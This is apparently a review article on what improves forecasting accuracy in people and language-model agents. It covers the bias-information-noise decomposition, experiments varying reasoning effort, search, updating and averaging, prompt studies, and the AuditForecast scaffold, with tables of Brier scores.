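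Adding forecasters is another form of effort, and it doesn't necessarily add information either. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to ways of combining forecasts. Averaging untrained people's probabilities reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by 0.07, but it also raised bias and lowered information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. The bias arose because averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%, which is too high when only about a fifth of the events happen. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little. A more complex Bayesian method, which assumes that forecasters disagree partly because they know different things, improved all three components using the same forecasts. The information in a combined forecast therefore depends on method as well as effort.

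### Assumptions and criticism

The model assumes that forecasters don't know how biased or noisy they are. Without this assumption, noise can't be distinguished from a lack of information, because people who knew they were unreliable would move their forecasts towards the base rate and look uninformed instead of noisy. The paper estimates that an untrained person has noise of 0.91 and information of 0.34, but if they fully corrected for the noise, they would appear to have no noise and information of only 0.09.

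The model counts even consistent overconfidence as noise. In the earlier calibration example, Forecaster C said 90% for a group of events of which only 60% happened. Nothing about C's forecasts is random, but the simple formula from the coin example gives them noise of 0.058 because they vary more than the outcomes justify. Since trained people were less overconfident, some of the "noise" that training removed may have been consistent overconfidence, which recalibration could also have corrected. Satopää and colleagues similarly suggest that training helped people see how far apart 90% and 95% are as betting odds (9 to 1 and 19 to 1).

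The remaining assumptions are less worrying. The model assumes that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that questions are independent. Forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.12. In simulations, the method recovered the true values reasonably well even when questions were moderately related or the hidden scores were not normally distributed.

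Commoncog's forum discussion *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases* includes the objection that the components are "statistical artefacts" and that the researchers assumed their model was correct and fitted it only to old tournament data. One participant wanted them to test a prediction from the model by experiment. The paper reports a small pilot of this kind, in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some people saw twice as many rounds, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw rounds with errors that always went in one direction. The model's estimates matched these changes. The pilot shows that the model can detect deliberately introduced distortions, but not that the tournament's forecasters made the same kinds of errors.

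### The model applied to AI forecasts

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), including Satopää and Tetlock, applied the BIN model to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They trained five versions on 7,076 questions about news events, each with a different scoring rule as the reward, and tested them on 965 others. The model wrote several answers to each training question, and training reinforced those that scored better than the group's average. Every version received the same news summaries. The table gives the reduction in Brier score from each component, as a share of the original model's score. A negative figure means that the component got worse.

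| Reward | Brier score | Bias | Noise | Information | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | | | | 663 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 454 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 1,089 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% | 363 |
| Beta score stressing low probabilities | 0.168 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 790 |
| Beta score stressing forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% | 2,692 |

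Lower bias was the largest or joint-largest source of improvement for every trained version, unlike in the human training experiments. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the original. The model seems to have learned from thousands of resolved questions how rarely such events happen, which people did not learn from a short training module.

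The versions trained on the logarithmic score and the Brier score were about equally accurate, but for different reasons. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both training runs three times, the Brier versions again had more information, and the logarithmic versions again had less noise and bias.

The two versions that wrote the longest answers gained the most information, as one would expect if more reasoning helps a model use its evidence. The version with the longest answers was also the noisiest and least accurate of the five. This is weak evidence about effort because Turtel and colleagues varied the reward, and answer length changed as a side effect.

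Noise in the BIN sense is broader than the variation between repeated runs of a model. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tested whether models could forecast the completion of late-stage cancer trials, found that repeated runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 percentage points. Random variation of that size adds only about 0.0004 to a Brier score. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130, so averaging repeated runs could remove very little of their error. DeepSeek's model was an exception, switching between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of the trials it forecast repeatedly.

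A model that reacts to the same irrelevant detail in every run is noisy by the BIN definition, but its runs will agree with one another. Different models may also share such reactions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The rest could come from shared bias, information gaps or noise, and the correlation doesn't show how much comes from each.

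## AI experiments that vary reasoning, search and updating

Researchers can test how effort affects an AI forecaster's accuracy by changing the model's reasoning-effort setting, an experiment nobody ran on the human forecasters. The result can be hard to interpret because a model on a higher setting may also search more, so a better score could come from longer thinking or from more information.

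### How FutureSim works

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) varied reasoning, search and updating within a single simulation that replays the news day by day from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026. The forecaster is a language model agent that can run searches and use other tools by itself. It starts with 330 open questions and 7.1 million archived news articles, and about 244,000 more arrive over the three months. Each day the agent can search the articles published so far and enter or revise forecasts before moving on to the next day. When a question resolves, the agent sees the answer and its own score.

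The questions come from Al Jazeera news reports and have no list of possible answers. One asks who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The agent has to come up with answers itself, up to five of them, and give each a probability. The total can be less than 100%. It then earns a Brier skill score:

score = 1 − the sum of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct answer if the agent did not name it. An agent scores 1 if it is certain of the right answer, −1 if it is certain of a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no forecast.

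In a sample forecast that Goel and colleagues published, GPT-5.5 gave 34% to Balendra Shah, who got the job, and 18%, 12%, 8% and 5% to four other people. That earns

1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²) = 0.51

An agent can name the right answer and still score below zero. One that gave the Seattle Seahawks, the eventual winners, a 15% chance of winning the 2026 Super Bowl, but gave the Chiefs 55%, the Bills 20% and the 49ers 10%, would score −0.075.

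A negative score means that the agent would have done better to give no answer. The agent may still know something useful but be overconfident. Suppose it names one answer that has a true chance *q* of being right, and states a probability *p*. Its expected score is 2*pq* − *p*², which is negative when *p* is more than double *q*. For an answer with a 30% chance, the expected score is 0.09 if the agent states 30%, zero if it states 60%, and −0.16 if it states 80%.

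The questions were hard. GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was right on only about 25% of them by the end. On 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four strongest models had the right top answer. In 27% of the cases where GPT-5.5's final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, finished with scores below zero in the standard software their makers recommend but did better in an improved version that Goel and colleagues built.

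### Reasoning effort in FutureSim

Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings, from "none" to "xhigh". Accuracy rose with effort up to "high" but did not improve at "xhigh". It was 24.8% at "xhigh", so it was presumably close to that at "high". The Brier skill score followed the same pattern, with the largest gain coming from allowing any reasoning.

With no reasoning, GPT-5.5's skill score was strongly negative, but its accuracy fell less, so the model could still name plausible answers but gave them probabilities that were far too high. Goel and colleagues also read other models' written reasoning and found that much of it went into choosing the probability. Some of the benefit of thinking longer therefore seems to come from better calibration, which recalibration might provide with less compute.

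GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls at "high" effort than at lower settings, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from thinking. The scaffold matters too, since Cao and colleagues found that low effort hurt GPT-5.4 much more in a loose scaffold than in a structured one. To separate the effects of thinking and searching, researchers would have to give the model the same documents at every effort setting.

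### Longer reasoning without search

Three other experiments varied reasoning in models that had no search tools, so extra information could not explain the results. None of these experiments closely resembles forecasting.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave GPT-5 descriptions of two ideas for improving AI systems and asked it which had scored better on a benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea with the two presented in either order, so random guessing would score 25%.

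| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 869 pairs about language processing | 57.7% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| 705 pairs from other fields | 42.8% | 45.3% | 46.0% |

The gains are small, and each step up in effort adds less than the one before. Training on past results helped much more on the first test set, where a far smaller model reached 77.1%. On the other fields, that model got 45.7%, no better than GPT-5. The task resembles forecasting because the model has to judge from a description how something will turn out. But all the results were already public, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training, and the test asks for a choice instead of a probability.

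In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models at low, medium and high effort to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Effort had no consistent relationship with error across the models. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, but only to 37% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's typical error was 23% or 24% at every level. The larger models were generally more accurate, whatever their effort level.

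Comparing effort levels can mislead when a model leaves many questions unanswered. In that study, DeepSeek's reasoning model left 89% of the questions unanswered at low effort because it used up its allowance, and the few it did answer were probably easy. This may explain why its typical error was only 6% at low effort but 24% at high effort. The questions were also about existing facts, whereas a forecaster often has plenty of evidence and has to work out what it implies. A model that lacks the relevant facts can't do much by thinking longer.

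The most negative result comes from *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026), a preprint that tested seven models on 45 items. The prompts asked for no reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or reasoning of any length. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5) on items with deeply uncertain answers, but did no harm on control items with definite answers. The drop was clear in the stronger open-weight models, weaker in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Bogdan argues that when a model can't distinguish its reliable inferences from its unreliable ones, each further step adds confidence without adding accuracy.

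This study includes forecasting questions but provides little evidence about forecasting accuracy. Only about a quarter of the pool of uncertain items are predictions, and the rest concern invented facts, ethical dilemmas and games of strategy. The predictions are about 2027 or later, such as whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total by 2030, so nobody can check them yet. Many items also accept "cannot be determined" as an answer, whereas a forecaster has to give a probability. The result is a reason to test longer reasoning on resolved questions. The FutureSim runs did that and showed no harm up to "xhigh" effort.

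### Search and new information

Goel and colleagues also kept GPT-5.5's reasoning effort at "xhigh" and changed the news it could use.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| News up to the day before resolution, with a separate run for each question | 31.2% |
| News arriving daily, in one run through the whole simulation | 24.8% |
| Only the news available on the first day, in one run through the simulation | 17.9% |
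| One search with the question's title, the day before resolution | About half the top row's figure |

Daily news added 6.9 points, or about 23 questions. With no new articles, the agent kept revising its forecasts, became increasingly confident, and ended with a negative skill score. So more effort on the same evidence made its probabilities worse.

The single search could return articles from the day before a question resolved, but the model did no better than when its news stopped in December. A question's title often doesn't contain the words needed to find the answer. To forecast who will become prime minister, for example, an agent might first have to find out which parties are ahead and then look up their candidates. The single-search runs also had a strongly negative skill score, so the model didn't lower its confidence enough when it had little evidence.

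*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar benefits across 12 models. The study replayed 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, dated between March and May 2026, and asked for forecasts of each event on several fixed dates. Most questions had several possible answers. Scores are on the 0 to 2 scale, where giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771.

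Every model did better with tools for searching and reading news and running calculations. The gains ranged from 0.096 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model without tools, to 0.197 for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the worst without them. GPT-5.5 went from 0.698 to 0.564. The best result, 0.546, was still well behind the market prices at 0.498, though the market may have had information missing from the news archive.

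With tools, the average score also improved as events unfolded, from 0.670 for the earliest third of the dates to 0.606 for the latest. Without tools it stayed near 0.769, even though the prompt gave the later date. With tools, scores improved by only 0.007 between dates with the least new evidence, compared with 0.071 between dates with the most. As with people, returning to a question seems to help mostly by replacing an outdated forecast.

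Across the 12 models, improvement over an event correlated more strongly with the amount of new evidence a model wrote down (0.74) than with the number of articles it opened (0.49) or searches it ran (0.31). With 12 models these figures are rough, and a strong model may both keep better notes and forecast better. Still, they suggest that the number of searches is a poor measure of useful effort.

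Search can also make estimates worse, as it did overall when Hobor and colleagues let models search the web for population statistics. Typical errors rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at that setting, seemed to improve. The researchers had calculated the statistics from raw survey data, so models could rarely find the exact number online and may have found a similar one that was wrong for the question. News forecasting is different because the latest reports contain facts that no model could have learned in training.

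Whether a higher effort setting improves research depends on the model. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports tests on about 1,900 resolved questions in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). It ran the same models with the same prompts in its own software and in each model maker's software. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in its maker's software, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear difference at high effort, but at maximum effort it scored 0.007 worse in its maker's software. The loss came from questions 60 days ahead, where a few forecasts missed badly.

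On a separate test of 169 web research tasks, FutureSearch reports scores for the same model at different settings. Higher is better.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Cost per task, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.514 | 0.532 | 0.553 | $0.24 to $0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.540 | $0.23 to $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.474 | 0.502 | $0.24 to $0.35 |
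| GPT-5 | 0.496 | 0.486 | 0.481 | $0.25 to $0.39 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did better at higher effort, while GPT-5 did slightly worse and cost 50% more. These results come from research tasks, but the forecasters in this section also depend on research skill. Someone choosing an effort setting would have to test it on the model they plan to use, since results from last year's model may not carry over.

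### Revising earlier forecasts

Updating is a form of effort that agents can skip. In early FutureSim runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models entered forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar until the end, so Goel and colleagues added prompts encouraging them to update. In the main results, GPT-5.5 took the most actions, about 4,000, and scored best, while Qwen3.6 Plus took the fewest and scored worst. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar number of actions.

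In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 got 24.8% of questions right when it revised its forecasts over three months, and 31.2%, or about 21 more questions, when it started from nothing the day before each question resolved. It had access to nearly the same news by the end in both cases, which suggests that agents update inefficiently. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to make full use of the news as it arrives.

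Anchoring, or staying too close to an earlier estimate, could explain this, but so could a difference in attention. The agent in the simulation took about 3,700 turns on 330 questions, or about 11 turns per question over three months. In the other setting it could concentrate on one question at a time. When it started afresh, the agent named the right answer more often, but its Brier skill score did not improve because it distributed its probabilities badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent should discard its old forecasts to get better probabilities.

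In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues tested anchoring more directly. They gave every agent the same poor starting forecasts, made by Qwen3.6 Plus, and let each one revise them during the simulation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved at all. None of them got back up to zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though they could see that they were losing points as questions resolved and could easily have withdrawn bad forecasts or shrunk their probabilities.

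The instructions may have caused some of this. The experiment's prompt told agents not to redo forecasts from scratch unless they found specific new evidence, and to skip questions without any. That is sensible if the existing forecasts are good, but an agent that inherits bad ones needs to reconsider them even without new evidence. A fairer test of anchoring would drop those rules or tell the agents that a weaker model had made the forecasts.

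Forecast-Dojo provides a cleaner comparison, because its agents inherited only their own work. The model started afresh on every date in one setting, while in the other it received a notebook containing its previous assessment, the evidence for it and any open questions. The notebook improved the average score for six models and worsened it for six. GPT-5.5 scored 0.007 worse with the notebook, which could be chance. Seeing its own earlier forecast therefore did not reliably make a model less accurate.

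The notebook did cut the cost per forecast, by between 8% and 33% across the five proprietary models. For GPT-5.5, the cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90. The savings were largest when little had changed since the previous date, because the model could reuse its findings. Memory also helped in FutureSim, where all three models that Goel and colleagues tested without it did worse. Agents with a memory more often kept a reasonable estimate when a search returned weak or old evidence. But the records also show models treating their old notes as established fact and making confident mistakes.

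*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares models' revisions with those of human forecasters. Its test, EvolveCast, uses 203 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. The researchers treated comments under a question as a sign that something had happened, then searched for a matching news article from the preceding week, which gave 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Each model forecast the question without the news and then with it, and the researchers compared the change in its forecast with the change in the crowd's.

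The models' revisions were often inconsistent and usually smaller than the crowd's. In the paper's illustration, a model raises its forecast by 5 points after news that raises the crowd's by 15. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models treat news as background and don't adjust their probabilities enough in response.

That conclusion probably goes too far. The crowd's change reflects everything that happened since the question opened, while the model gets a short extract from one article, so a smaller revision may be the right response. The measurements are also coarse. When models state their confidence, they choose a number from 1 to 10, so they can't revise by 5 percentage points. A formula also rescales the crowd's forecasts, so a rise from 55% to 70% becomes one from 53% to 62%.

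The models are also small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and they had no search tools. Larger agents can revise their forecasts much more like a crowd does. On Polymarket's question about Nepal's prime minister, GPT-5.5's revisions in FutureSim followed the market with a slight lag, and Goel and colleagues found the evidence it cited reasonable. It was ahead of the market for a time on the Super Bowl, but did much worse on the Grammys and a British by-election. These few markets can't establish a general pattern, but they show that the caution in EvolveCast is not a fixed property of language models.

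### Repeated runs and averaging

A developer can also use more compute by running the same model several times and averaging its forecasts. On average, one run's Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale) equals the score of the average of very many runs plus the variance between runs. Averaging *n* independent runs leaves 1/*n* of that variance, so five runs remove 80% of it, ten remove 90%, and fifteen remove 93%. This matches the results in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system. The system's Brier score fell sharply between one run and five, but only modestly between five and fifteen. The system uses ten runs.

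The gain from averaging depends on how much the runs disagree. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. The formula implies that the runs typically differed from their average by about 10 percentage points, and that even unlimited runs would only bring the score to about 0.141. For most models in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, the runs barely differed, so averaging could improve the score very little.

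Some of the gain from averaging ten runs with search may come from added information, because separate runs can enter different queries and read different pages. If so, averaging ten runs that all read the same documents would help less. The GPT-5.1 result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the added information.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the runs share. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) explains this with the formula for an effective number of runs, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.9, ten runs are worth about 1.1 independent ones. In that study, models ranked venture projects by their prospects, and one run of a stronger model did better than the average of ten runs from a cheaper one. The best ten-run average from a cheaper model had a correlation of about 0.55 with the actual ranking, compared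 with 0.69 for one run of GPT-5 at high effort and 0.63 for one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *CHAIN* (2026), averaging five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 gave only small gains, and a structured method with about the same number of model calls scored 0.032 better. Averaging can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, such as ignoring a base rate, but a different method might.

Combining different models helps only if their errors differ enough. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested four models on prediction-market questions. Their average scored 0.219 and their median 0.215, against 0.217 for the best single model (lower is better). Mixing the market price into the models' average improved the score much more, to 0.189 with equal weights and 0.179 with 80% of the weight on the market. The market price alone scored 0.176, better than either mix.

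FutureSearch did better by combining several agent runs. The combined forecasts scored 0.116 on its own set of resolved questions, compared with 0.120 for the best single agent, Claude Opus 5. The gain is small but statistically reliable. The company doesn't publish the combined system's cost, but it estimates that an ordinary forecast by a frontier model costs about $1 and one by the newest models at maximum effort costs more than $3. At $1 each, ten forecasts on each of 1,900 questions would cost about $19,000.

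Combining runs works best when they stay independent. When Goel and colleagues let three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 see the average of their current forecasts, the copies' forecasts moved towards that average, while those of separate runs diverged over time.

The best use of a fixed compute budget may be to divide it unevenly across questions. In *Allocation, Not Volume*, Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared three ways of using extra compute, with GPT-5.4-mini forecasting 228 yes/no questions. In the first, one model forecasts and another criticises the forecast. In the second, several copies of the model forecast the same question. In the third, the system makes an initial forecast with little compute and uses more only if that forecast is uncertain.

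| Policy | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster and critic | 76.8% | $1.67 |
| Several copies | 78.1% | $0.90 |
| More spending only where uncertain | 80.7% | $0.18 |

The gaps in accuracy are only six and nine questions, so they could be chance, and a count of correct answers doesn't measure the quality of the probabilities. The difference in cost is much clearer. With the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, the selective policy cost about one-thirteenth as much as the best group of copies and was not detectably less accurate. It also did better on cost and quality with models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. However, if a model's first forecast is confidently wrong, the policy won't give it the extra compute that might have corrected it.

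## AI experiments that impose a structured procedure

Developers can also change the steps a model follows without changing its compute budget. The easiest way is to rewrite the prompt. A scaffold can go further by requiring the model to fetch particular data, run calculations and record how it reached its answer. Brier scores in this section use the 0 to 1 scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

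### Prompts alone

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) answered the same 100 yes/no questions under every prompt. The questions came from ForecastBench, which mixes prediction-market questions with automatically generated ones about data such as share prices and temperatures. All resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search for news.

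Some prompts came from research on human forecasters. One told the model to start from how often similar events had happened and then adjust for the case at hand. Others came from AI research, such as an instruction to reason step by step, and a few offered incentives, such as a tip. The table shows how some of these prompts changed the Brier score. An asterisk marks changes that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

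| Prompt | Main analysis | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| State a general principle first | −0.011 | −0.015* |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Offer of a tip | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030* | +0.025* |
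| Propose several answers, evaluate them, choose one | +0.033* | +0.028* |

No prompt reliably helped in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models. The simple average makes the gains look more certain than they are, because it treats every forecast as independent even though four models answered each question and probably made similar mistakes. Even the largest gain was less than a tenth of the models' typical score of about 0.21.

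The two harmful prompts pushed forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13 points under the plain prompt and 20 points under the Bayesian prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the calculation properly. The models also had no new evidence to update on, since they had no search tool and could only recall evidence from training.

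In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts, added prompts from earlier papers and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers, and included two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 longer prompts reliably helped. Starting from the base rate and reasoning step by step had each seemed to help, but combining them made no difference, so the earlier gains may have been luck.

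One longer prompt, written by superforecasters, reliably made forecasts less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 0.023. It told the model to give odds, think of two or three related statements, say how the odds would change if each were true, and then settle on final odds. A procedure that works for an experienced forecaster may not work for a model that has to carry it out in a single answer.

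These models are now two years old, and a prompt that made no difference to GPT-4o might help or hinder a current model. But an earlier study by Pratt and colleagues (2024) also found that superforecasting prompts did not improve Google's PaLM 2 over a basic prompt.

Changing a prompt's format can reduce accuracy by more than good advice can restore. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, using two kinds of prompt with the same news summaries. The direct prompt told the model to act as a superforecaster, weigh factors that could move the forecast up or down, and give a range before a final number. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome.

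Most models did worse with the script. OpenAI's o3 went from 0.135 to 0.199 and GPT-4.1 from 0.154 to 0.184, while Qwen3-235B did very slightly better. A script set after the event needs a definite ending, so the model may have picked a plausible one and failed to account for its uncertainty.

### How AuditForecast builds a forecast

The stricter of the two scaffolds that Cao and colleagues tested is called AuditForecast. It combines the elements that did little or harm as prompts, a base rate followed by Bayesian updating, but adds live data, code and a fixed report that the model must fill in. The steps are:

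1. The model searches briefly to establish the current situation and the deadline, then decides whether a quantitative model fits the question. For a share price, it usually chooses a formula that treats daily movements as random.
2. It fetches the inputs that the formula needs, from sources such as Yahoo Finance, and runs code to calculate a base probability. If no formula fits, it estimates the base probability from its reading of the situation.
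3. It looks for developments that the base probability leaves out, with evidence for each. It drops any that the calculation already covers and merges any that have the same cause.
4. It gives each remaining factor a multiplier, above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely.
5. It converts the base probability into odds, multiplies the odds by every factor, and converts the result back into a probability.

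Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*), and *p* = odds / (1 + odds)

Suppose the base probability is 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the model finds two factors with multipliers of 2 and 1.5. A multiplier of 2 means the evidence is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The new odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

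The two factors add 23 points here. With a base probability of 90%, they would raise the odds from 9:1 to 27:1 and the forecast only to 96%. Adding 23 points directly would give an impossible 113%.

Multiplying is valid only if the factors are independent given the outcome. If the model finds two reports of the same ceasefire and gives each a multiplier of 2, a 20% forecast rises to 50%. Counting the ceasefire once would raise it to 33%. The third step is meant to prevent this double counting.

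Cao and colleagues publish a complete example, which asks whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. Overnight, the price was $296.71. From recent price movements and option prices, the model estimated that the shares typically moved by 1.53% a day, and the formula gave a 23.6% chance of closing above $300. The model then applied three factors:

| Factor | Multiplier | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
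|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability from the price formula | | 0.308 | 23.6% |
| Stock index futures fell overnight | 0.85 | 0.262 | 20.7% |
| The price had passed $300 several times but closed above it only once | 0.78 | 0.204 | 17.0% |
| Strong earnings and a large share buyback | 1.12 | 0.229 | 18.6% |

The shares closed below $300, so the forecast scored 0.035, against 0.056 for the base probability alone. Three "deep research" agents, which browse many pages and write long reports, gave the same event probabilities of 43%, 45% and 75%. One of them, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, attempted a similar calculation. It assumed a typical daily movement of 1% and a required rise of 0.7%, and put the chance at 30% to 40%, although the correct answer on those assumptions is about 24%. It then raised its forecast to 45%, largely because of the shares' recent momentum.

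The multipliers are still guesses. The report gives no data to support cutting the odds by 22% for the failures to close above $300, and the price formula assumes that such patterns don't matter. A base probability can also depend heavily on judgement. In a baseball example, Seattle had won 42% of its games and St Louis 58%. The formula printed in the report gives Seattle a 34% chance with those figures, but the model used 47% because it had first moved both teams' records towards 50% to allow for the small number of games. The report doesn't state how far it moved them.

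### Accuracy against a looser agent

Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast and the looser agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching, on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026. The models made each forecast within a week before the question resolved, so they could not have seen the outcome. The questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from FutureX, a benchmark that publishes new questions every week. Gemini 3 Flash ran at a different time on a different set of questions.

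| Model | Source | Questions | Looser agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 49 | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 562 | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 220 | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 49 | 0.1223 | 0.1211 | |
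| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 391 | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 251 | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FutureX | 67 | 0.1671 | 0.1324 | |

AuditForecast scored better in all nine comparisons. With GPT-5.4, it cut the Brier score by 9% on Polymarket and 15% on Kalshi. The larger gain on FutureX is less reliable, because the scores at each difficulty level imply that about five questions from the easiest level produced more than half of it.

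A smaller model with the scaffold can match a larger one without it. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4-mini with AuditForecast scored 0.1270, better than GPT-5.4 with the looser agent at 0.1342. The smaller model also did better on FutureX, but on Kalshi the larger model did slightly better, scoring 0.1028 against 0.1074.

Some of the gain may come from the tools rather than the procedure. AuditForecast has the model run code, whereas Cao and colleagues describe the looser agent as reasoning and searching. An experiment that gave both agents a calculator and told only one how to use it would isolate the effect of the procedure.

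### The scaffold and reasoning effort

The 90-question test of GPT-5.4 provides the most direct evidence on effort and method. AuditForecast beat the looser agent at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The gap was largest at low effort, where the looser agent became much less accurate while AuditForecast changed comparatively little. An explicit procedure seems to replace some of the reasoning a model would otherwise need, perhaps because the formula and the code handle steps that the looser agent has to reason through in prose.

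At medium and high effort, the scaffolded agent ran far fewer searches than the looser agent, so extra searching doesn't explain its better scores. Cao and colleagues show the scores at each effort level only in a chart, without a margin of error. If the two agents' forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points on events with about a 30% chance, the gap between their scores over 90 questions would have a standard error of about 0.01, roughly the size of the scaffold's gain on the larger Polymarket set. The scaffold's advantage is believable because it matches the main comparison, but its exact size at each effort level is unknown.

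Another test compared AuditForecast with the three deep research agents on 142 Polymarket questions. AuditForecast had the best Brier score and the lowest cost per question, and it ran far fewer searches. Two of the agents, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, use OpenAI models from 2025, so their weaker results may partly reflect the age of those models. The third, an open-source agent called smolagents, is the fairer comparison because it ran on GPT-5.4, as AuditForecast did.

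Deciding on a formula before searching also saves effort. In a smaller test on 37 events, the model averaged 11.7 searches per event when it worked in this order, and its base probabilities scored 0.0802. When it searched freely first and then built a formula from what it found, it averaged 23.9 searches and scored 0.0882.

### Which parts of the scaffold matter

Cao and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the scaffold, one at a time, on the same 37 events with GPT-5.4.

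| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.0764 |
| Adds and subtracts percentage points instead of multiplying odds | 0.0807 |
| Weighs the factors in prose, with no formula | 0.0815 |
| No check that factors lie outside the base probability | 0.0817 |
| No check that factors are independent | 0.0824 |

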